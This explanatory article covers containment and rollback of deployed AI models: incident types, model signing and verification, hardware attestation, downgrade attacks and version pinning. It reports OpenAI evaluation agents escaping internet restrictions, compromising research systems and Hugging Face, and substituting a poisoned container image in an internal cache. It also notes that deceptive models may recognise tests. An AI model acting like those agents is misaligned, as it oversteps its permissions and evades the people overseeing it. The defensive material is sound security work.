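# Containment and rollback of deployed AI models after security incidents

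## What makes up a deployed model and what an incident can change

Containment and rollback are ways to limit the damage when someone tampers with a deployed AI model, users turn it to harmful ends, or it takes actions that nobody authorised. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading or causing more harm, before the cause is fully known. Rollback means replacing the running version with an earlier one. Software engineers have long done both, and after a bad release they can usually restore the previous version and expect the old behaviour to return.

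That expectation is weaker for an AI model. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training. An operator stores them in files and loads them to run the model. Given some text, a language model uses its weights to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Serving software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nobody can tell everything the model will do from the weights alone, and the weights are only one part of the service that handles a customer's request.

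### One request through the service

Suppose an employee asks a coding assistant why last night's payroll export failed. The assistant's software sends the question to a provider and specifies a model by name. That name is often an alias that its owner can point to different versions, so the same name may reach different weights in March and April without any change to the customer's code.

The provider's routing software then picks a server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault at this step. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. A routine change in load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users got worse answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

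The operator's software puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the user's question before it reaches the weights. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April, as it explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A system prompt can also improve behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the prompt on its consumer site made the model handle harmful requests better.

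The weights compute probabilities for the next token, and the serving software uses them to produce text. An error in the serving software can look like damage to the weights. In late August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

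Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safety classifiers that monitor the exchange as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag something, a less capable model may answer instead, so a document that the employee didn't write could change which model replies. The effect of classifiers is clearest in Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic sells as two products "sharing identical model weights" but with different safeguards. Fable blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos will do for vetted customers.

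The model has to read logs and perhaps run a script to find out what happened to the payroll export. A model connected to tools that let it act on computer systems over many steps is called an agent. The tools and their permissions limit what a bad answer can do. A model without tools can only produce text, but one with write access to the payroll database can also change records.

The last component is stored memory, the notes and history that the service keeps and feeds back to the model later. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, which made Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. Memory also remains after the model version changes, so an instruction that an attacker plants there goes back into later sessions whichever weights are running.

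### Six kinds of incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-61 revision 3, takes its definition of an incident from federal law. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system. Violations or imminent threats of violation of law, security policy or acceptable use policy also count, so the definition includes a customer misusing a model that is working as designed.

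A faulty update does not fit the definition well, because the operator authorised it and there is no intruder. It still belongs here because it produces the same complaints. In both of its episodes, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing users' reports from ordinary variation in feedback.

| Incident | What happens | Would restoring earlier weights remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model files | Someone edits or replaces the files needed to load the model | Only if the change was to the weights, and the intruder can no longer get in |
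| Poisoned training data | Someone plants examples that teach the model unwanted behaviour | Only if the earlier version did not learn from the same examples |
| Stolen weights | Someone copies the weights | No |
| Misuse by users | People use a working model to do harm | No, though a weaker model may give them less |
| Unauthorised actions by an agent | A model uses its tools to do what nobody permitted | Seldom by itself |
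| Faulty update | The operator ships a change that makes behaviour worse | Only if the update changed the weights |

Altering a model's files is the change most like an ordinary software compromise. The files needed to load a model, called the model artifact, include the weights, configuration, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and sometimes loading code. If an intruder changed the loading code, restoring only the weights leaves that change in place.

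Poisoned data is harder to undo because the fault enters through training. Any checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) made after the bad examples were added may contain the fault. Even the earlier version may have the same backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.

Theft does not change the operator's own service. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangerous models after release, points out that corrections work only while the developer controls the model. It excludes openly released models for that reason. The same limit applies to a stolen copy, which the thief can run without the provider's classifiers or usage limits. In a related case, Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders took datasets,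 other AI-related data and billing records from the AI hosting company in October 2026. Revoking the compromised credentials keeps such intruders out but does not remove the copies they already took.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical misuse case in which a company raises the number of prompts a customer may send each hour. This makes a class of home-built agents practical for the first time, and journalists then find opposition forces using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. The model's weights stay the same throughout. Earlier weights can still help somewhat against misuse. For example, Anthropic passes some flagged cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, which reduces the help the user gets without otherwise restricting the user.

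In July 2026, OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is not evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same, because the models were being tested with reduced safeguards and the one mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only. It does illustrate why restoring old weights is a partial remedy. A different model might not have tried this, but changing the weights would not have fixed the vulnerabilities or undone anything the agents had already changed.

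Restoring earlier weights would have fixed none of the six faults in Anthropic's two accounts of faulty updates, even though rollback sounds most natural for this kind of incident. The faults were in routing, server configuration, compiled code, a default setting, session history and the system prompt.

Security teams may not notice some of these incidents. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that attacks specific to AI need not involve malware, a stolen credential or a network intrusion. For example, if an attacker persuades a customer-service chatbot to reveal another person's data, the network logs record the exchange as a successful request.

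### Containment, removal of the cause, recovery

Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. A containment measure may be an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that lasts a couple of weeks, or a permanent solution. They call the next stage eradication and define it broadly as mitigating an incident's effects. Their examples mostly address causes, though, so "removal of the cause" is a plainer name for this work. It includes deleting malware, disabling breached accounts, and finding and fixing every vulnerability that the attacker exploited. In recovery, staff restore systems to normal operation and confirm that they work normally.

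These stages overlap. Microsoft's security staff advise stopping ongoing harm first and investigating in parallel. For AI incidents, they aim to reduce active harm within the first hour, widen the mitigations over the next 24 hours, and then fix the source, however long it takes.

Rollback has no fixed place in this sequence. An operator choosing among restriction, rollback and shutdown may roll back within minutes to get a suspect version away from users, which is containment. The same step removes the cause only if the cause lay in what the operator replaced. Rollback used for recovery has to meet a higher standard, because Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, and remedying the root causes before returning a restored system to production. An emergency rollback usually happens before anyone knows the root cause, so it is provisional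 even if the service looks normal afterwards.

### Why reading the weights does not settle it

In conventional software, an investigator can trace a failure to a line of code, change the line, and show that the same input no longer produces the fault. Model weights do not allow this, because training adjusts vast numbers of them together until the model's outputs fit the data, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself. An engineer can read every weight and repeat the arithmetic for any chosen input, but cannot work out from the weights how the model will behave on all the inputs nobody has tried. This is why models are called opaque. For the same reason, comparing two versions of a model shows exactly which weights differ but not how the model's behaviour has changed.

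Opacity and randomness are different problems, though they often occur together. Serving software commonly picks each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so a prompt that produced something harmful today may produce something harmless tomorrow. Because rerunning the prompt may show nothing, Meghnagi and colleagues want investigators to reconstruct events mainly from logs. A model that always chose the most probable token would give repeatable answers to known prompts, but it would be just as opaque, because its answer to an untried prompt would still be unknown.

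Testing is the main substitute for inspecting a model's internals, but it covers only a sample of the model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why tests before release miss problems: the range of possible uses is too wide, some dangers arise only when a model interacts with other systems, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Tests can also miss ordinary faults. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Developers do inspect their models' internals, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes such analyses alongside a long programme of behavioural tests, which suggests that the company does not yet consider inspection sufficient.

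### Three questions to keep apart

After responding to an incident, teams have to check whether the intended version is running, whether the cause is gone, and whether the harm has stopped. Each check needs its own evidence.

Deployment records and logs of which model answered can help responders check whether the intended version is running, but outsiders may not have them. Anthropic says it tells users when a different model takes over a flagged request, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting under the name Claude Fable 5. Even when responders can confirm which weights and settings are in use, they still need to check whether those weights and settings are sound.

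Responders can't establish that the cause of an incident is gone until they have found it, and the symptom disappearing is poor evidence that they have. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround for the case they had found. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the root cause. A deeper bug that the workaround had been masking then began to affect users.

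Harm from an incident can continue outside the service even after the service itself is fixed. If someone has stolen the model's weights, the thief can keep using the copy after the operator has closed the security gap the thief used and is running exactly the version it intended.

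## Signing model files and checking the signature before loading

Operators use digests and signatures to check that a model's files belong to the version they intended to run. File names and dates are not enough, because an intruder who can replace a file can usually give the replacement the same name and date. A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity approved particular contents. An operator that checks both before loading a model can catch altered files. After an incident, it can run the same check on a saved copy before restoring it.

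Software companies were signing code long before model developers did. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face and found signed commits (signed records of a change) in only 132 of them, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid.

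The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has since developed a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025, and the foundation formalised the format that June.

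### How the format works

An OMS signature covers all of a model's files together, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain. Signing and checking take five steps:

1. The signing program computes a digest for every file in the model artifact, for example with the SHA-256 algorithm. It can split very large files into pieces and process them in parallel.
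2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest, which it puts into a standard form so that the same files always produce the same text.
3. It wraps the manifest in a standard statement format called in-toto and signs it. The statement and the signature go together into an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
4. It stores the envelope in a bundle with whatever a verifier will need to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. The bundle is a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
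5. Before the model loads, the verifier checks the signer and the signature, computes the digests of the files on disk again, and compares them with the manifest. Every digest has to match.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix signed files that were never meant to work together. An old configuration file and new weights might each have a valid signature even though nobody had tested or approved the combination. A single signature over the whole list prevents this.

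*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature straight after download and again just before the software loads the files into memory. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing just before publication. That signature protects customers from changes made after release, but cannot by itself reveal an earlier change in NVIDIA's own pipeline.

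### Long-lived keys or short-lived certificates

OMS works with several kinds of signing key. Traditionally, a company generates a key pair, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants to check its signatures. This needs no outside service and works on an isolated network. But the company has to protect the private key for as long as it is in use, and replace it everywhere if it leaks.

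Sigstore, an open-source project with a free public signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. A person logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training job presents its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The service records the signing event in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, and the proof of that entry goes into the bundle. A verifier can therefore still confirm that the signature was made properly years after the certificate expires.

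Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, mainly because most developers do not want to manage keys and because anyone can audit its log. However, signing then depends on an identity provider and an outside service, and the public can see who signed something and when. Organisations that object to this can run a private Sigstore instance or use ordinary keys.

### An example with four files

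Suppose a company releases a model as three weight files and a configuration file, and signs the manifest through Sigstore as releases@example.com. A customer downloads the files and the signature, but somebody changes one byte in the second weight file before the customer loads the model. The digests below are invented and shortened; a real SHA-256 digest is usually written with 64 characters.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest computed before loading |
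|---|---|---|
| config.json | 5c1e… | 5c1e… |
| weights-1 | 9a40… | 9a40… |
| weights-2 | 2b7d… | e816… |
| weights-3 | c35f… | c35f… |

The digest of the second weight file no longer matches, so verification fails. The mismatch does not show how serious the change is, since either a damaged download or a planted backdoor could cause it. Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, verified the signature, and then deleted config.json. The next check failed with a signature mismatch, although the weights were intact.

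The intruder might try to hide the altered byte by putting the new digest into the manifest. All four digests would then match, but the signature check would fail because the company signed the original manifest.

An intruder could instead add a fifth file containing code, which the loading software might run. The four original files would still match the manifest, but the verifier normally rejects any file not listed there. However, version 1.1.0 of the signing software added an option to ignore unlisted files, according to Sigstore's release notes. The option is convenient when a model's folder also holds notes or logs, but it also lets the folder with the intruder's code pass verification. Operators who use it need to make sure that the loading software opens only files listed in the signed manifest.

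An intruder could get past all of these checks by computing new digests for the altered model, writing a new manifest and signing it with their own Google account. The digests would match and the signature would be valid, so a verifier that accepts any signer would load the model. To reject it, the verifier must require the signer to be releases@example.com, authenticated by the company's identity provider. For this reason, Sigstore's *model_signing* makes users configure verification themselves because, according to its documentation, "there are no sensible defaults". CoSAI likewise recommends checking the signer against the organisation's own policy before checking the files.

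Finally, a failed check has to stop the model from loading. A bug in version 1.0 of the command-line tool made it report success and return the exit code for success after a failed verification. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have loaded an altered model. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.0.1. Operators can guard against similar faults by periodically altering a copy of a model and confirming that their system does not load it.

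### When an attacker can sign as the company

Requiring a named signer does not help if the attacker has that signer's key or account. Someone who steals a long-lived private key can sign altered models on their own computer, where the company cannot detect it. Once the company finds out, it has to tell every customer to stop trusting the key and sign its good models again with a new one. Signatures from before the theft also become suspect because, according to Red Hat, a bundle signed with an ordinary key carries only the public key or certificates as proof, so it offers no independent evidence of when it was signed.

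OMS tools also support keeping the private key inside a hardware device, which makes the key much harder to copy. An intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to request signatures from the device.

With Sigstore, signers have no long-lived key to steal, and a stolen certificate soon expires. The weak point is the account or automated job behind the signer's identity, because an attacker who takes it over can obtain new certificates in its name. Each signature the attacker makes leaves an entry in the public log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for their own identity and mentions a monitoring tool under development. The log does not block false signatures, and a company that never checks it may learn of the takeover from a customer. The times recorded in the log also let responders separate releases signed before the takeover from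 those signed after it.

The choice of signing identity also affects how easily an attacker can misuse it. A company can have an automated job sign its models under an identity that names the code repository, the job and the branch. An attacker who steals a staff password can then sign a model under that identity only if the staff account can also change the job. Broad permissions weaken this protection. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found that anyone with write permission in a Hugging Face organisation could modify any model the organisation owned. If a hub signed every upload automatically, it would sign a malicious change from one of those accounts too.

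Attackers may not need a signing key if they can alter the model before its owner signs it. Public accounts of the 2020 SolarWinds attack describe intruders inserting code while the company was building its software, which the company then signed and shipped as a normal update. CoSAI, however, cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked keys.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Google's assurance that users can trust a signed model assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If someone has planted poisoned examples in the training data, the developer may unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and every later signature check will confirm that customers have received exactly that model. CoSAI warns that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, so a valid signature is not evidence that the model behaves safely.

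Signers can add further claims to the signed statement, such as the model's provenance or its score on a benchmark. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, defines provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how something was produced. For a model, a provenance statement might name the training process and the datasets. The signature prevents anyone else from changing these claims, but the signer could still have been mistaken or dishonest. CoSAI says customers who discover a false claim should trust that signer less in future, but this doesn't help anyone already running the model.

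Provenance is most useful once an incident has begun. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, responders can search provenance statements for every model trained on it. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that without such records, responders cannot tell whether a fault began in the model, in a parent model or during fine-tuning. Cisco's toolkit tries to fill this gap by comparing models' structure and weights for signs of a common origin. It may identify models related to a suspect one, but similarity is weaker evidence than a record made at the time of training, and it cannot show that any of the related models are clean.

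A signature check covers only the files the verifier read, as they were when it read them. Somebody with write access could replace a file between the check and the loading of the model, or tamper with the model once it is in memory. In a proposal for an internet standard, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs model files at rest but does not cover the outputs of a running model. A customer who receives a suspicious answer therefore cannot use the file signature to prove which weights produced it.

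### What hardware attestation adds

Hardware attestation helps confirm that the running model matches the files that were checked. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change. The processor computes digests of the software that starts there and signs them with a key held in the chip. The signed message includes a random number chosen by the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old response as new. The verifier can then compare the digests with those of the software it expected.

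Weights need an extra step because they usually arrive as separate files after the software has started. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose developers put the expected digests in the hardware-attested software image. A startup program compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with those digests, and the model cannot load unless they match. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that the server compute the digest of the weights it has loaded and add it to the signed evidence. Outsiders can inspect the server's source code, so they have reason to trust the digest even though the weights stay secret.

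Neither method requires recomputing the digest for every answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes hashing the weights once at startup and using that digest in all later attestations. This relies on the protected memory to keep the weights unchanged after startup. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) instead tries to make hashing faster by running it on the graphics processors that already hold the model.

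Attestation can also cover parts of the service other than the weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. This would help with incidents in which the weights are intact but another part of the service has changed.

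Attestation evidence is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that a valid signature does not show whether the key was used with authorisation or extracted from the chip by an attacker, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. Attestation therefore gives strong evidence against a remote intruder or a careless administrator, but weaker evidence against someone with the skill and physical access to attack the server. It also does not check how the model behaves, so a backdoored model can pass as easily as a clean one.

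### Withdrawn versions that still verify

Suppose the company in the example finds a backdoor in version 2 of its model, withdraws that version and releases version 3. Version 2 still has a valid signature, because neither its files nor its signer has changed. An intruder who can write to the company's model store could put version 2 back with its original signature, and a verifier that checks only the files and the signer would accept it. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack. An engineer could also restore version 2 by mistake during an emergency rollback, because it was the last version that seemed to work.

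Neither the OMS format nor attestation solves this problem, because neither gives the verifier up-to-date information about which versions the publisher still approves. The OMS format contains a list of files with their digests, a space for annotations and a signature, none of which shows that the publisher has since withdrawn the model. With attestation, a server running version 2 can produce genuine evidence that it is running version 2, even if the publisher no longer approves that version.

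The simplest way to tell the verifier which versions have been withdrawn is a revocation list, a signed list of their digests. The verifier rejects any file whose digest is on the list. However, an intruder who controls the network or the model store may be able to block the latest list and supply an older copy, which also has a valid signature.

The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, gives the signed list of approved files a version number and an expiry date. Each client records the highest version number it has seen and rejects any list with a lower one, so an intruder cannot make it accept an earlier list. If the intruder blocks new lists, the client's current list eventually expires and the client stops accepting it. Short expiry times limit how long an intruder can keep a client on an outdated list, but a failure in the publisher's own signing service could then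 soon prevent healthy servers from loading a model.

These rules still allow a deliberate rollback. The publisher issues a new list that has a higher number than the last and names the older model as current. Clients accept the older model because the list naming it is new. Sigstore uses The Update Framework to distribute the keys for checking its own signatures, but an operator who wants the same protection for model versions has to build it separately.

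Withholding a decryption key is another way to enforce a withdrawal. Pogorelec describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that OPAQUE released in September 2026. Under it, weights stay encrypted until a server proves that it meets the model builder's conditions. Before releasing the key, a key broker checks the server's attestation, including whether it is fresh and whether the certificates behind it have been revoked. The builder can withdraw access later. Refusing the key prevents the next launch but does not by itself stop an already decrypted copy. The standard is at an early stage. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on real hardware from several manufacturers, but all 91 tests in the public suite use synthetic evidence.

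### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

NVIDIA has gone further than the other large publishers described here. It has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and the catalogue marks them with a badge. Customers are responsible for checking the signatures, and NVIDIA instructs them to download the certificate they need from NGC. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a first-time customer's check would still succeed. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the certificate from an earlier download or by confirming it through another channel.

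Other publishers are still experimenting. IBM signs Granite models, and its instructions name the one identity that customers should accept, but it calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes work with Kaggle, Google's model hub, to sign models automatically at upload under the uploader's identity, with access controls on who may sign for an organisation. The article describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the result a prototype and an experiment, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle signs models routinely.

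Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, relies mainly on scans for protection. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists scans for malware, leaked secrets and dangerous content in pickle, a file format that can run code when loaded. These scans can find known attacks, but they do not establish who made a model or whether anyone has changed its weights. In April 2026, Help Net Security reported that many model repositories still offered limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin or history. NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, but the purchase was still pending in December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

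Enforcement of signature checks lags behind signing. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave users to ensure that models are verified at deployment. The project's remedy is an add-on for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run services across groups of servers. The add-on checks the model before the service starts and blocks the service if the check fails. But it acts only on services that have a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a team that forgets the label gets no check and no warning. Its developers described it as an early proof of concept.

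Individual operators can set stricter rules. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, demonstrates a Kubernetes cluster that reads a signed list of a model's components and rejects the model because of its licence, even though the model is properly signed. An operator could use the same kind of rule to block withdrawn versions, if somebody keeps the list of them current.

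## Fixing the exact version and keeping an earlier one ready

An operator can return to an earlier version only if it knows exactly which version that was and can still run it. A signature confirms who approved a set of files, but it may not identify the version, because a company may have signed a dozen versions of the same model. Most customers of a commercial provider never receive the files, so they depend on the model name they send with each request. Version pinning means configuring a system to use one exact version instead of whichever is current. For these customers, how well it works depends on the kind of model name they use.

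### Four kinds of name

| Kind of name | Example | Who can change what it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | claude-sonnet-4-5 | The provider, whenever it releases a new version |
| Provider snapshot | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | The provider, which promises not to |
| Repository commit | Commit 7be1… in a model's Hugging Face repository | Nobody, but the owner can delete it |
| Content digest | SHA-256 digest 41c9… of a signed manifest | Nobody |

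The model behind an alias can change often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company changed the model behind its chat-latest alias on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with every new release and promises two weeks' notice by email. If an alias switched to a new version the day before an incident, that version is an obvious possible cause, so responders need the date of the switch. That date can be hard to find afterwards. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. Customers can avoid the problem by logging the exact version name with each response, if the provider returns one.

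A snapshot is a named version that its provider says it will not replace under the same name. Customers cannot reliably tell from a name's form whether it refers to a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing snapshot. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI recommends snapshots for consistent behaviour, but its *GPT-6 Astra* listed only the undated name gpt-6-astra for that model in September 2026. OpenAI's changelog also calls chat-latest a snapshot, although the company regularly updates it. Customers therefore need to read what the provider promises about each name, and they must trust that promise because they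 cannot see the weights.

Customers can check more for themselves when a model is openly released. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed with Git, a system that records every change as a commit. Its loading software uses the latest commit on the main branch unless the user specifies another, so anyone with write access can change what customers who haven't specified one download next. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so any edit produces a different identifier. For large weight files, the commit contains a small pointer with the file's SHA-256 digest. However, the owner can delete the repository or rewrite its history, which makes the identifier useless to anyone who has not kept a copy of the model.

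A content digest identifies files independently of any repository, whether they are on a laptop, in a backup or in a cloud store. It does not show where they are stored, so an operator that wants to be able to roll back has to keep both the digest and the files.

### A trusted name with different content

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the danger of relying on a name inside a company's own network. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. That attack involved a container image, which is a package holding a program and everything it needs to run, rather than a model. OpenAI kept copies of outside images in an internal cache run with Artifactory, and its systems requested them by name.

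From 9 July, an agent in a cybersecurity evaluation exploited an unknown vulnerability in that cache. Related agents had uploaded their own image to an account on an outside storage service. The agent then sent a request that Artifactory interpreted one way when choosing where to store the result and another way when choosing where to fetch it from. As a result, Artifactory fetched the agents' image and stored it under the name of a trusted image for CyberGym, a security benchmark. The purpose was to make the agent's assigned target start from the substituted image, so that the agent could run commands there and complete its task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the image.

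A digest check would have exposed the substituted CyberGym image, because its contents, and therefore its digest, differed from those of the approved image. The expected digest would have to come from somewhere the agents could not write to, because the cache would have returned the substitute's digest. Servers that load model weights by name from an internal store have the same weakness, and the same check works there.

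### The release record

Other parts of the service can still change after the weights are pinned. A release record lists the exact version of everything that determines a deployed model's behaviour. The invented example below is for the payroll assistant from the first section. The middle column assumes the company runs an openly released model on its own servers. The last column shows how much of the record the company could complete if a provider ran the model instead.

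| Part | Company runs the model | Provider runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, configuration | Commit 7be1…, manifest digest 41c9… | Snapshot name only |
| System prompt | payroll-prompt.txt, commit a93f… | The same for its own prompt; any text the provider adds may be unknown |
| Classifiers | Input filter, digest d07b…, blocks at a score of 0.80 | Usually unknown |
| Serving software | Container image digest 6e52…, sampling temperature 0.2 | Usually unknown, apart from settings sent with the request |
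| Tools | Database connector 4.2, read-only access | The same for its own tools |
| Retrieval data (documents the service searches for the model) | Copy of the index from 2 November, digest f318… | The same if the company hosts the index |

Each entry in the record needs to describe a combination of components that ran and passed its tests. Otherwise, an engineer restoring service might combine October's weights with November's prompt, which nobody has tested together. The record should also include the test results and the dates each release was in use. Responders can use these to look for the last trusted version, meaning the most recent earlier version with evidence that the incident did not affect it. An intruder who can alter the service should not be able to alter its record, so the company should keep the record on a separate system and sign it.

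Each entry must also point to something the company can still retrieve. OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends keeping prompts in version control, where staff can review, compare and roll back changes. OpenAI used to let customers store prompts on its platform and refer to them by an identifier, but it set 30 November 2026 as the feature's shutdown date. After that date, a release record containing only the identifier would not be enough to recover the prompt.

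Retrieval data is the hardest part to preserve because it may change every hour. Keeping a full copy of each state is expensive for a large index. A company could save a copy every day and log the changes in between, so it can rebuild the index as it was just before an attacker added a document.

### Outputs that change under a fixed version

The three serving faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 were all in parts of the deployment that a customer cannot record, so pinning a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 would not have protected anyone from them.

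Although the routing fault peaked at 16% of requests, about 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. According to Anthropic, misrouting was far rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached Google Cloud by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September.

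The fault that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the configuration change that caused it. Neither outside platform had this fault. A customer with access to Sonnet 4 through a second platform could have compared the two, traced the problem to Anthropic's servers, and moved its traffic without changing models.

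The third fault was in the code that selects tokens. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable ones. A code change on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) exposed a compiler bug that made this method return completely wrong results for some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar symptoms. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution.

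Anthropic now warns customers that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling can change while the weights stay fixed. If a stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. Repairs can also change a model's behavior. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the two models processed images. It kept the model names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

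### Testing which model an API serves

Customers who cannot inspect the servers can still compare outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early statistical test for this. An auditor sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the provider's API, with the same sampling settings, and collects several answers to each prompt. Some answers will differ even if the two models are identical, so the test checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

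To measure this, it compares two answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matching tokens. If two 50-token answers match at 12 positions, their similarity is 12. The auditor then calculates a distance between the two sets of answers:

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the API set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time to learn how large a distance chance alone can produce. An original distance larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones counts as evidence of a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

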